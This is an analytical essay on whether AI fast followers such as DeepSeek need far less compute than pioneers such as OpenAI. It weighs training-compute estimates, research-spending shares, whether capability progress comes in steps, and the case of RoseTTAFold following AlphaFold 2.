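# Fast followers in AI: how much less compute catching up takes, and what that does to the race

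## The claim that followers need a tenth of the compute

In artificial intelligence, a fast follower is a developer that reaches a given level of ability soon after another developer, the pioneer. Building an advanced AI model takes a vast amount of calculation on specialised chips. People in the field call this amount compute, and measure it in arithmetic operations (FLOP) or in money spent on chips. How much compute a follower can save matters to firms and to governments, especially those of the United States and China. If catching up takes little compute, a lead that cost billions of dollars may last only months, and a pioneer that wants to slow down for safety has little time to do so. Leads last longer when catching up takes a lot of compute, and a country that controls the supply of chips can then hold its rivals back.

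One estimate, that followers need a tenth of the pioneer's compute, comes from a meeting in Beijing on 26 January 2025. Six days earlier the Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, a model that roughly matched the American company OpenAI's o1 on standard tests. Guangmi Li, who runs the investment firm Shixiang, brought together AI researchers, investors and practitioners to discuss how DeepSeek had done it, and notes from the meeting appeared on the Chinese platform WeChat. Schneider, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek*, translated the notes for the newsletter ChinaTalk and put the attendance at "dozens". A second translation, Momentum Asia's *Why big techs didn't use the DeepSeek approach*, puts it at "more than 10 people". The notes omit the speakers' names. A third version, Geopolitechs' *An Informative Closed-Door Discussion on DeepSeek*, includes a disclaimer that the views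 belong to no particular person or institution.

The participants divided developers into explorers and followers. They thought AI advances like a step function, with flat stretches followed by jumps. In their view, explorers use compute to find the next jump, and followers then make the same jump with much less.

The translations differ slightly on what the tenfold figure means. In the version by Schneider and colleagues, the compute that followers need has "decreased by a factor of 10", and Momentum Asia also has a tenfold decrease, which would mean that following takes less compute than it used to. Geopolitechs has "an order of magnitude lower", which compares followers with explorers. The speakers probably meant the comparison, because it fits better with the headings above the passage in all three translations and with the next sentence, about explorers having to train many models. Either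 way, the figure is a remark from people in the industry, and the notes contain no calculation for it.

The participants also qualified the claim. They said that much of what explorers spend is invisible to outsiders, and that without this spending the next step might never come. Followers also cannot shrink their budgets at will. When a team is trying out a new direction, ten thousand chips may do little better than a thousand, but with only a hundred, each attempt takes so long that useful results are unlikely. The participants added that R1's success did not mean training would become cheaper.

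### How a model is made

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In pre-training, developers run trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) through the model and adjust the parameters so that it predicts the next token better. The model gains a broad command of language and facts but is still awkward to use, so developers make it more usable in post-training. They may train it on worked examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning). They may also use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to a question, a program or another model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Both o1 and R1 are reasoning models, and reinforcement learning has led them to write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer.

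Outsiders can work out how much compute each stage of DeepSeek's training took. *What went into training DeepSeek-R1*, by the research group Epoch AI, does this using the company's own papers. DeepSeek built R1 on top of V3, a model it had released in December 2024. The usual rule for pre-training is 6 operations per parameter per token. V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so pre-training took 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

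The reinforcement learning took about 8,000 rounds. If each round had 1,024 questions with 64 answers apiece, and answers averaged 4,000 tokens, the model wrote about 2 trillion tokens. At 8 operations per parameter per token, that is 6 × 10^23 FLOP, a fifth of the pre-training compute. The number of questions and answers per round is a guess based on an earlier DeepSeek project, because the R1 paper doesn't report it. Half as many questions would take half the compute.

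These figures cover only the final training run, which produces the released model. Research compute also includes the experiments, failed runs and generation of training data that come before it. A company's research compute can rise even as the compute for its final runs falls. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, OpenAI used less compute for the final run of GPT-5, its 2025 model, than for that of GPT-4.5, but probably used more to develop GPT-5 overall, since its projected research and development spending on compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

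The stages also help to explain why the participants in Beijing thought it unusually easy to catch up on reasoning. A reasoning model needs good data and careful training, but its architecture (the layout of the function itself) had hardly changed from that of ordinary language models. They argued that reinforcement learning mainly made the model pick correct answers more reliably. They doubted that R1 had extended the limits of what models could do, and thought it had made an existing level of ability easier to reach. They expected catching up from scratch to be harder for long-text or multimodal ability (handling images and sound as well as words). Schneider and colleagues' translation has "LLMs" (large language models) where the other two have long text, but long text makes more sense because R1 is itself a large language model. So the people who offered the figure of a tenth were looking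 at a case they considered easy.

### R1 against o1

The best numerical support for a tenth comes from comparing R1 with o1. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts R1's training compute at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, close to the sum of the two figures above, and o1's at 4 × 10^25. The R1 estimate is based on details that DeepSeek published. OpenAI has published nothing comparable, and Epoch AI calls its o1 figure a "speculative guesstimate". For that figure, Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI built o1 on the earlier GPT-4o and that post-training added little compute.

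In a separate estimate of OpenAI's spending on compute, Epoch AI gave a range of 1 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4o and assumed that training o1 and its sister models added between 1% and 30% of the base model's compute. Combining the two low ends and the two high ends puts o1's total between 1 × 10^25 and 6.5 × 10^25 FLOP. On those figures, R1 used between a sixteenth and two fifths as much compute as o1, a range that includes both a tenth and a third.

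The comparison also cannot show that copying a new method takes a tenth of the compute its discoverer used. On Epoch AI's assumptions, nearly all of the difference between R1 and o1 lies in pre-training, where V3 used about a tenth of GPT-4o's presumed compute. But OpenAI pioneered reasoning with o1, and training a model to reason took much less compute than pre-training. R1's reinforcement learning took roughly 6 × 10^23 FLOP, while OpenAI's equivalent, on the ranges just given, took between 1 × 10^23 and 1.5 × 10^25. DeepSeek may have used a twenty-fifth as much compute as OpenAI on the new step, or six times as much. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* uses R1 as a baseline for guessing at o1, with the warning that the two may differ in scale. The comparison is better evidence that by late 2024 DeepSeek could train a good base model with relatively little compute.

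The two models were also not quite equal. DeepSeek reported scores for both on 11 benchmarks, and o1 scored higher on six. Epoch AI expected o1 to be somewhat better overall, because developers tend to publish the scores that make their own models look good. The participants in Beijing noted that DeepSeek had given up multimodal work to concentrate on language, and thought this might partly explain its success. Two models with similar scores in mathematics and coding may differ in their other abilities, and the compute OpenAI spent on those abilities makes it look less efficient in the comparison.

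### What DeepSeek's costs leave out

DeepSeek reported training V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, and the run works out to 2.66 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, Epoch AI put the cost at about $5.3 million. The most widely circulated figure, repeated for instance in Second Thoughts' *China’s DeepSeek Adds a Weird New Data Point to The AI Race*, was $5.5 million. When R1 came out, DeepSeek had not disclosed the cost of the further training that turned V3 into R1. Epoch AI estimated it at around $1 million and thought the estimate was about equally likely to be too high or too low.

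The arithmetic doesn't support some commentators' suspicion that DeepSeek hid its true costs. If anything, Epoch AI found the V3 run more expensive than it should have been, because the chips delivered only about 23% of their theoretical speed. But people misread the cost figure. As the policy researchers Heim and Huang pointed out, it covers only the final pre-training run and excludes staff, preliminary experiments, data purchases and infrastructure.

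In 2021 High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind DeepSeek, put 1 billion yuan (roughly $150 million) into a computing cluster with about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips, according to *The Madness of High-Flyer* (于, 2023), an interview with the fund's founder. Sources disagree about how many chips DeepSeek had by early 2025. Participants at Shixiang's meeting said it had those 10,000 older chips and perhaps 3,000 H800s, and dismissed a claim of 50,000 as certainly wrong. Heim and Huang repeated a report of 50,000 H800s. Even on the lower count, the V3 run used only about a sixth of the company's chips. Heim and Huang inferred that DeepSeek probably needed a great deal of compute for the trial and error through which it learned to use less, which would make V3 weak evidence that chips matter little.

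Liang Wenfeng, who founded both High-Flyer and DeepSeek, had distinguished research from copying in May 2023, before DeepSeek had a model to show. When Yu suggested that research would cost more, he agreed. He said a company that only wanted to copy could work from public papers and open-source code and would need only a few training runs, or could fine-tune a model that someone else had released. Research meant "all kinds of experiments and comparisons", with more compute and better people. He was explaining why he meant to do research despite the expense, so DeepSeek is an odd example of cheap copying.

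Liang seems to hold the same view now. In July 2026, minutes of a long meeting between him and investors leaked, and Gelonghui published a Chinese text, noting that neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed it. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* reports that the leak angered him so much that he paused a funding round, which suggests that the text is broadly genuine. In it, he estimates that training a model as large as the biggest American ones would take 200,000 of Huawei's newest chips, not counting research. He says DeepSeek could force such a run through but could not do enough research beforehand to make it worthwhile.

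### Three claims in one phrase

"A tenth of the compute" can mean that the follower's final training run is smaller, that the follower uses less compute across all its research and development, or that reaching a given ability now takes less compute than it did when the pioneer got there. People easily confuse these meanings, and the evidence for each is different.

The useful measure is the follower's ratio, which is the follower's compute divided by the pioneer's for the same capability. Comparing R1's final training run with o1's gives a ratio of about 1/10, but o1's figure is uncertain, so the ratio is too. This version of the claim has the most evidence behind it, but it covers only the final training run, not the compute used before it.

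The ratio for research compute is defined the same way, except that both totals also include experiments, failed runs and data generation. It can be much higher or lower than the ratio for final runs, so you can't work out one from the other. Suppose a pioneer uses 10 units of compute on its final run and 90 on everything before it, while a follower uses 1 and 20. The follower's ratio is 1/10 for final runs but 21/100, about a fifth, for research compute. If the follower used 4 units before its final run instead of 20, its ratio for research compute would be 1/20.

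The argument made in Beijing was about research compute. The participants said that explorers have to train many models, while followers know the goal from the start and can use other people's results to guide their work. That is a good reason to expect followers to run fewer experiments. But the R1 and o1 figures don't measure experiments, so the best-documented number and the best argument support different claims.

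Direct evidence on research compute is thin. In the leaked minutes, Liang describes DeepSeek as one to two years behind the United States while using a twentieth of its compute. Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* gives the lag as 12 to 18 months, based on the same remarks. The 1/20 figure is weak evidence of a follower's ratio, because Liang calls it a "narrative" and does not say whether it includes the compute that serves customers or which American company he has in mind. Epoch AI observes that the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI still spend much more on experiments than on final runs, so copying has not removed their need to experiment. Its author doubts that copying ideas helps developers with little compute much more than those with a lot, since ideas flow in both directions. Training on the outputs of a pioneer's models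 seems more useful to the author, who tentatively guesses that it makes a tenfold gap in compute several times smaller without closing it.

The third meaning has little to do with following. Algorithms and data improve, so everyone, including the pioneer, can reach a fixed level of capability with less compute each year. The factor by which the requirement falls in a year is the catch-up efficiency. Heim and Huang found V3's modest budget unsurprising for this reason, and added that the same improvements let a company with a bigger cluster build something stronger. Meta's Llama 3 70B, from earlier in 2024, took about twice V3's compute and did significantly worse on benchmarks, which Epoch AI attributes to architectural improvements that Llama lacked. Meta had trained its model a little earlier with older methods, and DeepSeek's advantage did not come from reusing Meta's discoveries.

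A short formula separates the passage of time from the rest. Let g be the catch-up efficiency and L the lag in years between pioneer and follower. Time alone cuts the cost to 1/g^L of what the pioneer paid. The follower's ratio for final runs is then

r = s / g^L

where s stands for everything else, such as copied ideas, borrowed data or narrower aims. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the requirement falls threefold a year. A follower that arrives one year late with a ratio of 1/10 owes a factor of 3 to the calendar and a factor of about 3.3 to other causes. If it arrives two years late with the same ratio, time accounts for a factor of 9 and almost nothing is left over. The same headline number can describe a brilliant imitator or a developer that merely waited.

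OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, seven months before V3. At the assumed rate, the compute required would roughly halve in that time, which leaves a factor of about five to be explained by DeepSeek's other advantages. An advantage that large is hard to reconcile with what Liang said about DeepSeek before R1. Heim and Huang quote him as saying that the company needed twice the computing power for the same results, and that getting less out of its data doubled this again, to four times as much. If so, s should have been above 1.

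Perhaps DeepSeek closed that gap with V3. OpenAI may also have used less compute on GPT-4o than Epoch AI guesses, or devoted a good part of it to images and sound. To settle the matter, we would need to know what it would have cost OpenAI to build a model like o1 in January 2025, with everything it knew by then, but OpenAI has never published that figure.

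## Does AI progress come in steps?

The participants in Beijing linked their tenfold compute saving to the idea that AI advances in steps, each made possible by a new method. On this view, the pioneer stays at the same level while the follower catches up, so the follower has a fixed target. If capability rises smoothly instead, the pioneer will have moved past today's level by the time the follower reaches it.

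### What a staircase and a slope predict

Suppose the pioneer's models improve by 14 points a year on some index of capability, and the follower reaches every level five months later. If all 14 points come in one jump every 12 months, the follower trails by 14 points for five months, then catches up and stays level for the other seven. If the points come evenly, the same five-month lag keeps the follower about 6 points behind (14 × 5/12) all year.

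When steps come close together, progress is much like a steady climb. If the pioneer gains 3.5 points every three months, a follower with a five-month lag is always one or two steps behind. The follower draws level only when its lag is shorter than the time between steps.

| How the pioneer improves | Gap to a follower with a lag of 5 months | Time level | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 points every 12 months | 14 points for 5 months, then none for 7 | 7 months in 12 | 5.8 points |
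| 3.5 points every 3 months | 7 points for 2 months, then 3.5 for 1 | never | 5.8 points |
| 14 points a year, evenly | 5.8 points all the time | never | 5.8 points |

The average gap is the same in every row. If steps of height h come every T months and the follower lags by L months, the average gap is h × L/T, where h/T is the rate of progress. An average over several years therefore can't show whether progress is stepped or smooth. That requires tracking whether the gap opens and closes or holds steady. A single comparison can mislead badly, because when steps are far apart it shows either a wide gap or none, depending on the month. The Beijing meeting came right after R1's release, when a follower had just caught up or nearly so.

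The value of being first also differs between the two pictures. Some customers will switch only to a much better model, say one that is 10 points ahead. The pioneer can win them for five months of the year on the long staircase, but never on the slope. Other customers always want the best model, however small the difference. The pioneer keeps them all year on the slope, but has to share them for seven months on the staircase. So the staircase favours a pioneer that can earn its money back quickly from a large lead, while the slope favours one that can earn enough from a small, permanent lead.

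### Reasoning models and the trend since 2024

To test these predictions, we need a measure that covers several years. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one scale. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 on it, and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

Reasoning models are the best candidate for a step. Claude 3.5 Sonnet held the record until OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini on 12 September 2024, and o1-mini scored 136.6. The record had been rising by about 6 points a year, so that release brought roughly a year's progress. The full o1 added another 6 points in December. Other developers quickly copied the method. DeepSeek's R1 scored 139.7 in January 2025, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 141.8 in February.

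So far this fits the step-function view, but the flat stretch that view predicts never came. Epoch AI fitted one straight line to the record-setting models without reasoning and another to those with it. The first line rises by 6 points a year and the second by 14. The lines were about 4.7 points apart on the day o1-mini came out. By June 2026 the reasoning line had reached 162, and the older line would have reached about 144 if extended. Only a quarter of that gap existed at the start, and the rest built up gradually. The extended line is hypothetical, since developers stopped building frontier models of the older kind, but the reasoning line is enough to show that the frontier barely paused. Thirteen models set records between September 2024 and June 2026, all within about 2.2 points of that line, and no record lasted longer than three and a half months.

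DeepSeek's gap to the record did not close either. It was 3 points when R1 came out, 5 when DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025, and between 5 and 12 when the company released later flagship models, up to August 2026. If progress followed the long staircase, the gap would fall to zero and stay there for a while.

The index contains one real plateau. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and no model beat it until February 2024, when Claude 3 Opus did so by 0.3 points. Epoch AI counts this as the longest lead on the index. Followers needed nearly all of that time to catch up with GPT-4.

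The strength of the evidence for a break in 2024 depends on the measure. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to earlier data on four measures of capability, then checked how well each predicted the later data. On three of the measures, the best fit was a pair of lines, with a one-off jump and progress two to three times as fast for reasoning models, but several smoothly accelerating curves did almost as well. These three measures lean heavily towards mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. The fourth measure, based on unusual machine-learning tasks with only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The timing is also uncertain, because an earlier Epoch AI analysis dated the acceleration on the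 index to April 2024, five months before o1.

None of the eight curves had several steps, so the comparison could find a single break but could not rule out a series of small ones. Small steps are quite plausible. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that frontier companies regularly find improvements that multiply the value of their compute, often by about 1.2, sometimes by 2 and once in a while by 10 (quoted in Josephson, 2025, *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*). A developer that finds many small improvements and a rare large one will make fairly even progress with an occasional jump.

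In the leaked minutes of July 2026, DeepSeek's founder, Liang, also described progress as a series of steps. He has watched it up close, but his account is an opinion rather than a measurement. He also put DeepSeek one to two years behind, which is hard to reconcile with long flat stretches between steps. If the steps came more than two years apart and progress was flat between them, a follower with that lag would catch up before the next step. So if DeepSeek is always behind, either the steps come closer together or progress continues between them.

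### The jump of November 2026

The trend had its hardest test on 9 November 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported a score of 174. The previous record was 169, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The line Epoch AI had fitted to records up to June was at about 168 that day, and Epoch expected nine out of ten new records to fall between about 164 and 174. Fable 5.2 was at the top of that range and 6 points above the line, nearly three times as far as any of the 13 records used to fit it. The line would not reach 174 until about five months later.

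Part of the jump may be catching up, because by mid-August the record was 2 points below the line. No model had yet beaten the 162.5 that Claude Fable 5 scored in June. The scores also change. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gave Astra 166 points, 3 fewer than the later figure. That difference is more than half the gap between Astra and Fable 5.2. Epoch AI had also just changed how it calculates the index, though this moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about 1 point on average.

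About a week after Fable 5.2 came out, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that OpenAI's model shared the top of the index with it. A week is far too short to copy a method and train a model with it, so OpenAI must have been working on its model in parallel. If this was a step, two developers took it at almost the same time. Hong also gave both models real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and neither met the standard the organisation expects of an employee, so a jump on the index doesn't necessarily mean an equally large jump in usefulness.

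Bogaart and colleagues mention that AI systems could be speeding up progress by contributing to AI research, but they treat the score as a single data point. Records over the next few months should provide more evidence. The old trend line reaches 174 in mid-April 2027. If the record is still about 174 then, the frontier will have jumped and then stayed flat, as the step-function view predicts. If records keep rising by 14 points a year from the new level, the pattern will be a jump followed by steady growth, as in 2024 but with a smaller jump in November. Faster growth than that would point to an acceleration.

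### Why releases look like steps

Even perfectly smooth progress would look like steps to users, because a developer improves its methods every week but releases a major model only every few months. Each release includes all the improvement since the last one. OpenAI released o1, o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 about four months apart, and the score rose by 4.4, 2.9 and 3.3 points. A developer that improved steadily by 14 points a year and released every four months would add 4.7 points each time. Because several developers release at different times, the record across all of them rises in smaller steps, which averaged 2.2 points between September 2024 and June 2026.

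How large a step feels also depends on which models a person has been using. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, calling Claude Fable 5 the biggest step up he had felt since Claude Opus 4.5 the previous November. Fable 5 raised the overall record by less than 1 point, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro was already almost as good. But it scored nearly 5 points more than Anthropic's previous model and 12.5 more than Opus 4.5, so someone who used only Anthropic's models would have felt a much larger jump.

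Usefulness can also jump when ability crosses a threshold. After Opus 4.5 came out, Cherny noticed that he had been programming only in a terminal for weeks, and uninstalled his old editor. A model that gets a task right only slightly more often than its predecessor may be the first one people trust to do it alone, and they then change how they work almost overnight.

A burst of releases can also make measured progress look faster than it is. To guard against this, Epoch AI repeated its comparison of curves with scores interpolated between releases, and the main results held.

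The index has the opposite fault, because averaging many benchmarks can hide jumps in particular skills. In Lee's breakdown, Astra scored a record 170 on mathematics but only 164 on software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 had 167. If mathematics jumps in one month and programming in another, the combined score may climb fairly evenly. The index is therefore good evidence against all abilities jumping at the same time, but weaker evidence against jumps in individual skills.

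### A few large innovations

Better evidence for steps comes from the history of training methods. According to an earlier estimate, better algorithms made training language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find out which inventions were responsible, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, took a small modern model, swapped its components one at a time for alternatives, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same prediction error. Most swaps changed the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, the components they tested improved efficiency by less than a factor of ten.

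They then compared whole designs at several sizes. Today's language models are Transformers, an architecture that dates from 2017. Before that, developers often used the LSTM, a network that reads text one token at a time and keeps a memory of what it has read. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a fairly easy target for prediction error, and 29 times less to reach a harder one, which takes larger training runs. Extending the curves gives a factor of about 77 at the training budgets of 2017 and at least 352 at those of 2023.

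Gundlach and colleagues call this kind of improvement scale-dependent. If you plot models' ability against their training compute, an ordinary improvement moves the whole curve sideways, so every developer's compute needs fall by the same factor. A scale-dependent improvement makes the curve steeper, so the factor is larger for developers with more compute.

Gundlach and colleagues identified one other scale-dependent change, in how compute is divided between model size and the amount of training data. An influential 2020 recipe, known as Kaplan scaling after its lead author, put too much compute into size. Chinchilla scaling, which replaced it in 2022, increases size and data in proportion. At 2023 compute budgets, this correction improved efficiency by a factor of 3.7. The gains from the Transformer (352), the correction (3.7) and everything else (about 2.6) multiply to a total of 3,360.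 Because the gains multiply, their shares are best compared using logarithms, and on that basis the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total. They conclude that algorithmic progress is more "punctuated" than smooth trends suggest, with rare changes of architecture between long periods of refinement.

The same results also explain how one invention can produce a smooth trend. The Transformer arrived in 2017, but its advantage over the LSTM kept growing for years because developers kept using more compute, with the amount used for notable models growing about fourfold a year. Gundlach and colleagues worked through an example in which a developer trains ever larger Transformers without inventing anything new. These models appear to become 63% more efficient each year when compared with LSTMs, but their advantage over an earlier type of Transformer stays constant, so by that comparison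 the rate of progress is zero. An outsider who measured only the first trend might think that researchers were steadily making discoveries.

The exact figures are somewhat uncertain. Epoch AI points out that the LSTM experiments stayed below 10^17 FLOP, while the totals apply to training runs about 100,000 times larger. A small error in the slope becomes a large one when extrapolated that far. The experiments also left out improvements in training data, which Epoch AI thinks may explain much of the progress. Developers have moved from raw web text to filtered and partly synthetic data aimed at the tasks they care about. That would explain why capability has recently improved without much growth in training compute, which scale-dependent algorithms cannot explain. Data tends to improve gradually, so the more of the progress it explains, the less that progress looks like a series of steps.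 The study also stops in 2023, before reasoning models.

Still, the main finding fits what happened on the index after o1. A new method gives an immediate gain, and developers then spend years getting more out of it with more compute, better data and refinements. Progress then looks like a series of ramps, each starting with a small step. A follower can copy the method quickly and still be behind, because the pioneer has kept improving it.

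### What a follower with little compute gains

Scale-dependent methods help a small follower less than a large pioneer, even if both know the same things. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the total gain since 2012 is about 20 times for a training run of 10^16 FLOP, but 3,360 times at the 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10^22. On average, the gain grows about 2.3-fold for each tenfold increase in compute. If a pioneer has ten times its follower's compute and both switch from the methods of 2012 to those of 2023, the follower's model gets much better in absolute terms, but it falls further behind. The gap between them, measured in the compute the old methods would have needed, widens from a factor of 10 to about 23. If the pioneer has a hundred times the compute, the gap widens from 100 to more than 500.

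A follower with less compute than the frontier labs can still have enough to benefit from techniques that work best at large scale. Josephson's example is DeepSeek's V3. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about eleven times as many chip-hours to train, on the more powerful H100 chip, yet V3 scores 4 points higher on the index. Josephson credits several techniques, such as using only part of the model for each token, and judges that the most effective ones work best at large scale. DeepSeek could use them because V3's training run was more than 200 times larger than the 2023 budget in Gundlach and colleagues' estimate. A university group or small start-up would have gained much less from the same techniques.

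Such developers are left mainly with improvements that work at any size. Josephson's team tested three of these on a model with 165 million parameters. They change how the model keeps its internal numbers in range, represents word order and uses the chip's memory. Together they made training about 3.5 times as efficient. The team put the Transformer's gain at 10 to 50 times, but only for developers with enough compute. The line between improvements that work at any size and those that need a lot of compute is rough, because the team relied partly on published work to classify them and did not test each method at several sizes.

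Such methods are also hard to find with little compute. Multi-query attention, a memory-saving technique from 2019, offered no obvious benefit on the small models of the time because they had memory to spare. It became important only as models grew, so a follower that tested it on a small model might well have discarded it. The researcher Tom Davidson objects that developers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that algorithms have kept improving although few companies can afford the largest runs. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company may now use dozens or hundreds of H100 chips. That is enough to reveal many methods that work only at scale, and more than most outsiders can spare.

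A follower can avoid much of this difficulty and save research compute by waiting until a pioneer has shown that a method works at scale. But knowing the method does not by itself make the final training run smaller. With the same method and equally good data, both developers need the same compute to reach the same level.

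## What the follower saves by not having to search

A follower can save research compute by skipping experiments that the pioneer had to run, including the many that failed. The saving depends on how many experiments it can skip and on the size of the final run.

### A formula for the saving

Suppose the pioneer runs N experiments and the follower runs n, each experiment uses c units of compute, and both then do a final training run of size F. The follower's ratio for research compute is

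r = (n × c + F) / (N × c + F)

Suppose the final run uses F = 100 units of compute, and the pioneer first runs N = 90 experiments that use c = 10 units each. The pioneer uses 90 × 10 + 100 = 1,000 units in total. A follower that skips every experiment uses only the 100 units of the final run, or 10% of the pioneer's total. If it still needs 20 experiments, it uses 300 units, or 30%.

| Experiments the follower runs | Follower's research compute | Follower's ratio | Final run's share of the follower's compute |
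|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10% | 100% |
| 20 | 300 | 30% | 33% |
| 45 | 550 | 55% | 18% |
| 90 | 1,000 | 100% | 10% |

The ratio can't fall below 10% here, because the follower still has to do the final run. Only a smaller final run would lower that limit. If better algorithms had halved the compute needed for that run by the time the follower started, the follower with 20 experiments would use 250 units, or 25%.

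Real experiments also differ greatly in size. Suppose the pioneer used its 900 units on 80 small experiments of 5 units each and 10 large ones of 50. A follower that skips all the small experiments and repeats only four of the large ones again uses 300 units. Its savings therefore depend more on whether it can skip the large experiments than on how many it can skip in total.

### How companies divide their research compute

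To apply the formula, we need to know how much of a pioneer's research compute goes into final runs, but companies rarely publish this. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares estimates for OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI).

| Company | Period of spending | Research compute | Share spent on final runs |
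|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The OpenAI figures are an earlier Epoch AI estimate. The totals for the other two companies come from documents they published when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated what the final runs cost. They counted the models each company released in the year starting three months after the spending period began, because companies pay for research before a release. They divided each model's training FLOP by the chips' probable speed to get chip-hours, then multiplied those by a rental price of $1.50 to $3 an hour. For pre-training, they assumed that chips reach 15% to 35% of their theoretical speed.

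Final runs made up 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research compute, so a follower that could repeat them at the same price, without a single experiment, would have spent about a tenth as much. Of the available calculations, this is the most favourable to the figure from Beijing.

A follower that skips much of the search should put a larger share of its compute into final runs, as the first table shows. If its final run is as large as the pioneer's, its ratio is the pioneer's share divided by its own. A follower that repeated OpenAI's final runs but divided its budget as MiniMax does would have a ratio of 9.6/22.6, or 42%. With Z.ai's division, the ratio would be 78%, and both figures are far above a tenth.

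MiniMax's share is particularly uncertain because the company also makes Hailuo, a family of video models. Denain and Wu estimate that training Hailuo 02 cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, close to Z.ai's. The true share for its other models is probably somewhat higher, because the total still includes the research behind Hailuo.

In total, MiniMax spent less than 3% as much as OpenAI, and Z.ai about 4%, but these ratios don't measure how much less it takes to catch up, because both companies' models were well behind OpenAI's. The totals also cover different periods, and OpenAI's includes basic research and models it never released, while Z.ai's includes only the computing it bought from others, not its own hardware.

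Spending is also an imperfect measure of computation. Chips sit idle more often during experiments, when jobs fail or researchers stop to find errors, so a dollar spent on experiments buys fewer operations than a dollar spent on final runs. If OpenAI's experiments ran at half the speed of its final runs, the final runs would account for about 17.5% of the FLOP used for both, and a follower repeating those runs would need at least that fraction of OpenAI's total. The shares may also have changed since 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, including compute for serving customers.

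### How knowledge reaches the follower

How much searching a follower can skip depends on what it finds out about other developers' work. Papers and open-weight models give the most detail. Researchers also gossip, and some change employers, taking knowledge of what failed as well as what worked. Followers can also study a rival's product and try to work out how its makers built it.

At the very least, a follower learns that the goal is achievable. People in the field compare this to the four-minute mile: after Roger Bannister first ran a mile in under four minutes in 1954, several others soon did too. Epoch AI suggests that one lab's breakthrough may similarly convince others that they can match it, so they put much more effort into trying. In a post quoted in International Intrigue's *Did China just dethrone OpenAI*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it is relatively easy to copy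 something that you know works, and extremely hard to do something new when you don't know whether it will work.

A made-up example shows how valuable this fact alone can be. Suppose a pioneer pursues several goals, of which only one in five is reachable. Each goal has ten possible approaches. One of them works if the goal is reachable, and none works if it isn't. The pioneer tries the approaches one at a time and gives up after the tenth. A reachable goal takes 5.5 experiments on average, and an unreachable one takes 10. Since there are four unreachable goals for every reachable one, the pioneer runs an average of 5.5 + 4 × 10 = 45.5 experiments per success.

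A follower that knows only that the goal is within reach needs 5.5 experiments on average. If it also knows that the answer is among five of the ten approaches, it needs 3, and with the full recipe it needs 1. Most of the saving comes from avoiding goals that are out of reach. If the pioneer could tell in advance which goals were within reach, it would also need only 5.5 experiments, and that knowledge alone would save the follower nothing.

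### Rebuilding AlphaFold 2

An example from biology shows what a follower can do with a rough description. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. AlphaFold 2, a system from Google's AI company DeepMind, predicts that shape from the sequence of amino acids. DeepMind presented it in late 2020 at CASP14, a contest held every two years to test such predictions. AlphaFold 2 was much more accurate than any other entry, but DeepMind gave only an outline of how it worked.

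In *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a three-track neural network*, Baek, DiMaio and colleagues (2021) list five design features of AlphaFold 2 that they knew from the conference. For instance, AlphaFold 2 took in the sequences of related proteins directly, and DeepMind had trained the whole network at once, from the sequence to the final three-dimensional coordinates. With no published method to copy, the team tried many ways of combining these features. Their first successful network processed the sequence and a map of distances between amino acids in two parallel tracks, and it did considerably better than the runner-up at CASP14. Adding a third track for the three-dimensional coordinates improved it further. David Baker, who leads the laboratory, told *Science* that the work was "really based on their advances", as GeekWire reported.

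The team published RoseTTAFold in July 2021, on the same day that DeepMind published its full method. Epoch AI estimates that training RoseTTAFold took 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP, about half as much as AlphaFold 2. But RoseTTAFold was less accurate. It scored about 80% on the contest's proteins, on a measure of how closely predicted shapes match the real ones, while AlphaFold 2 scored about 90%. So the comparison doesn't show how much less compute a follower needs to match the leader, and the estimates also leave out both teams' experiments.

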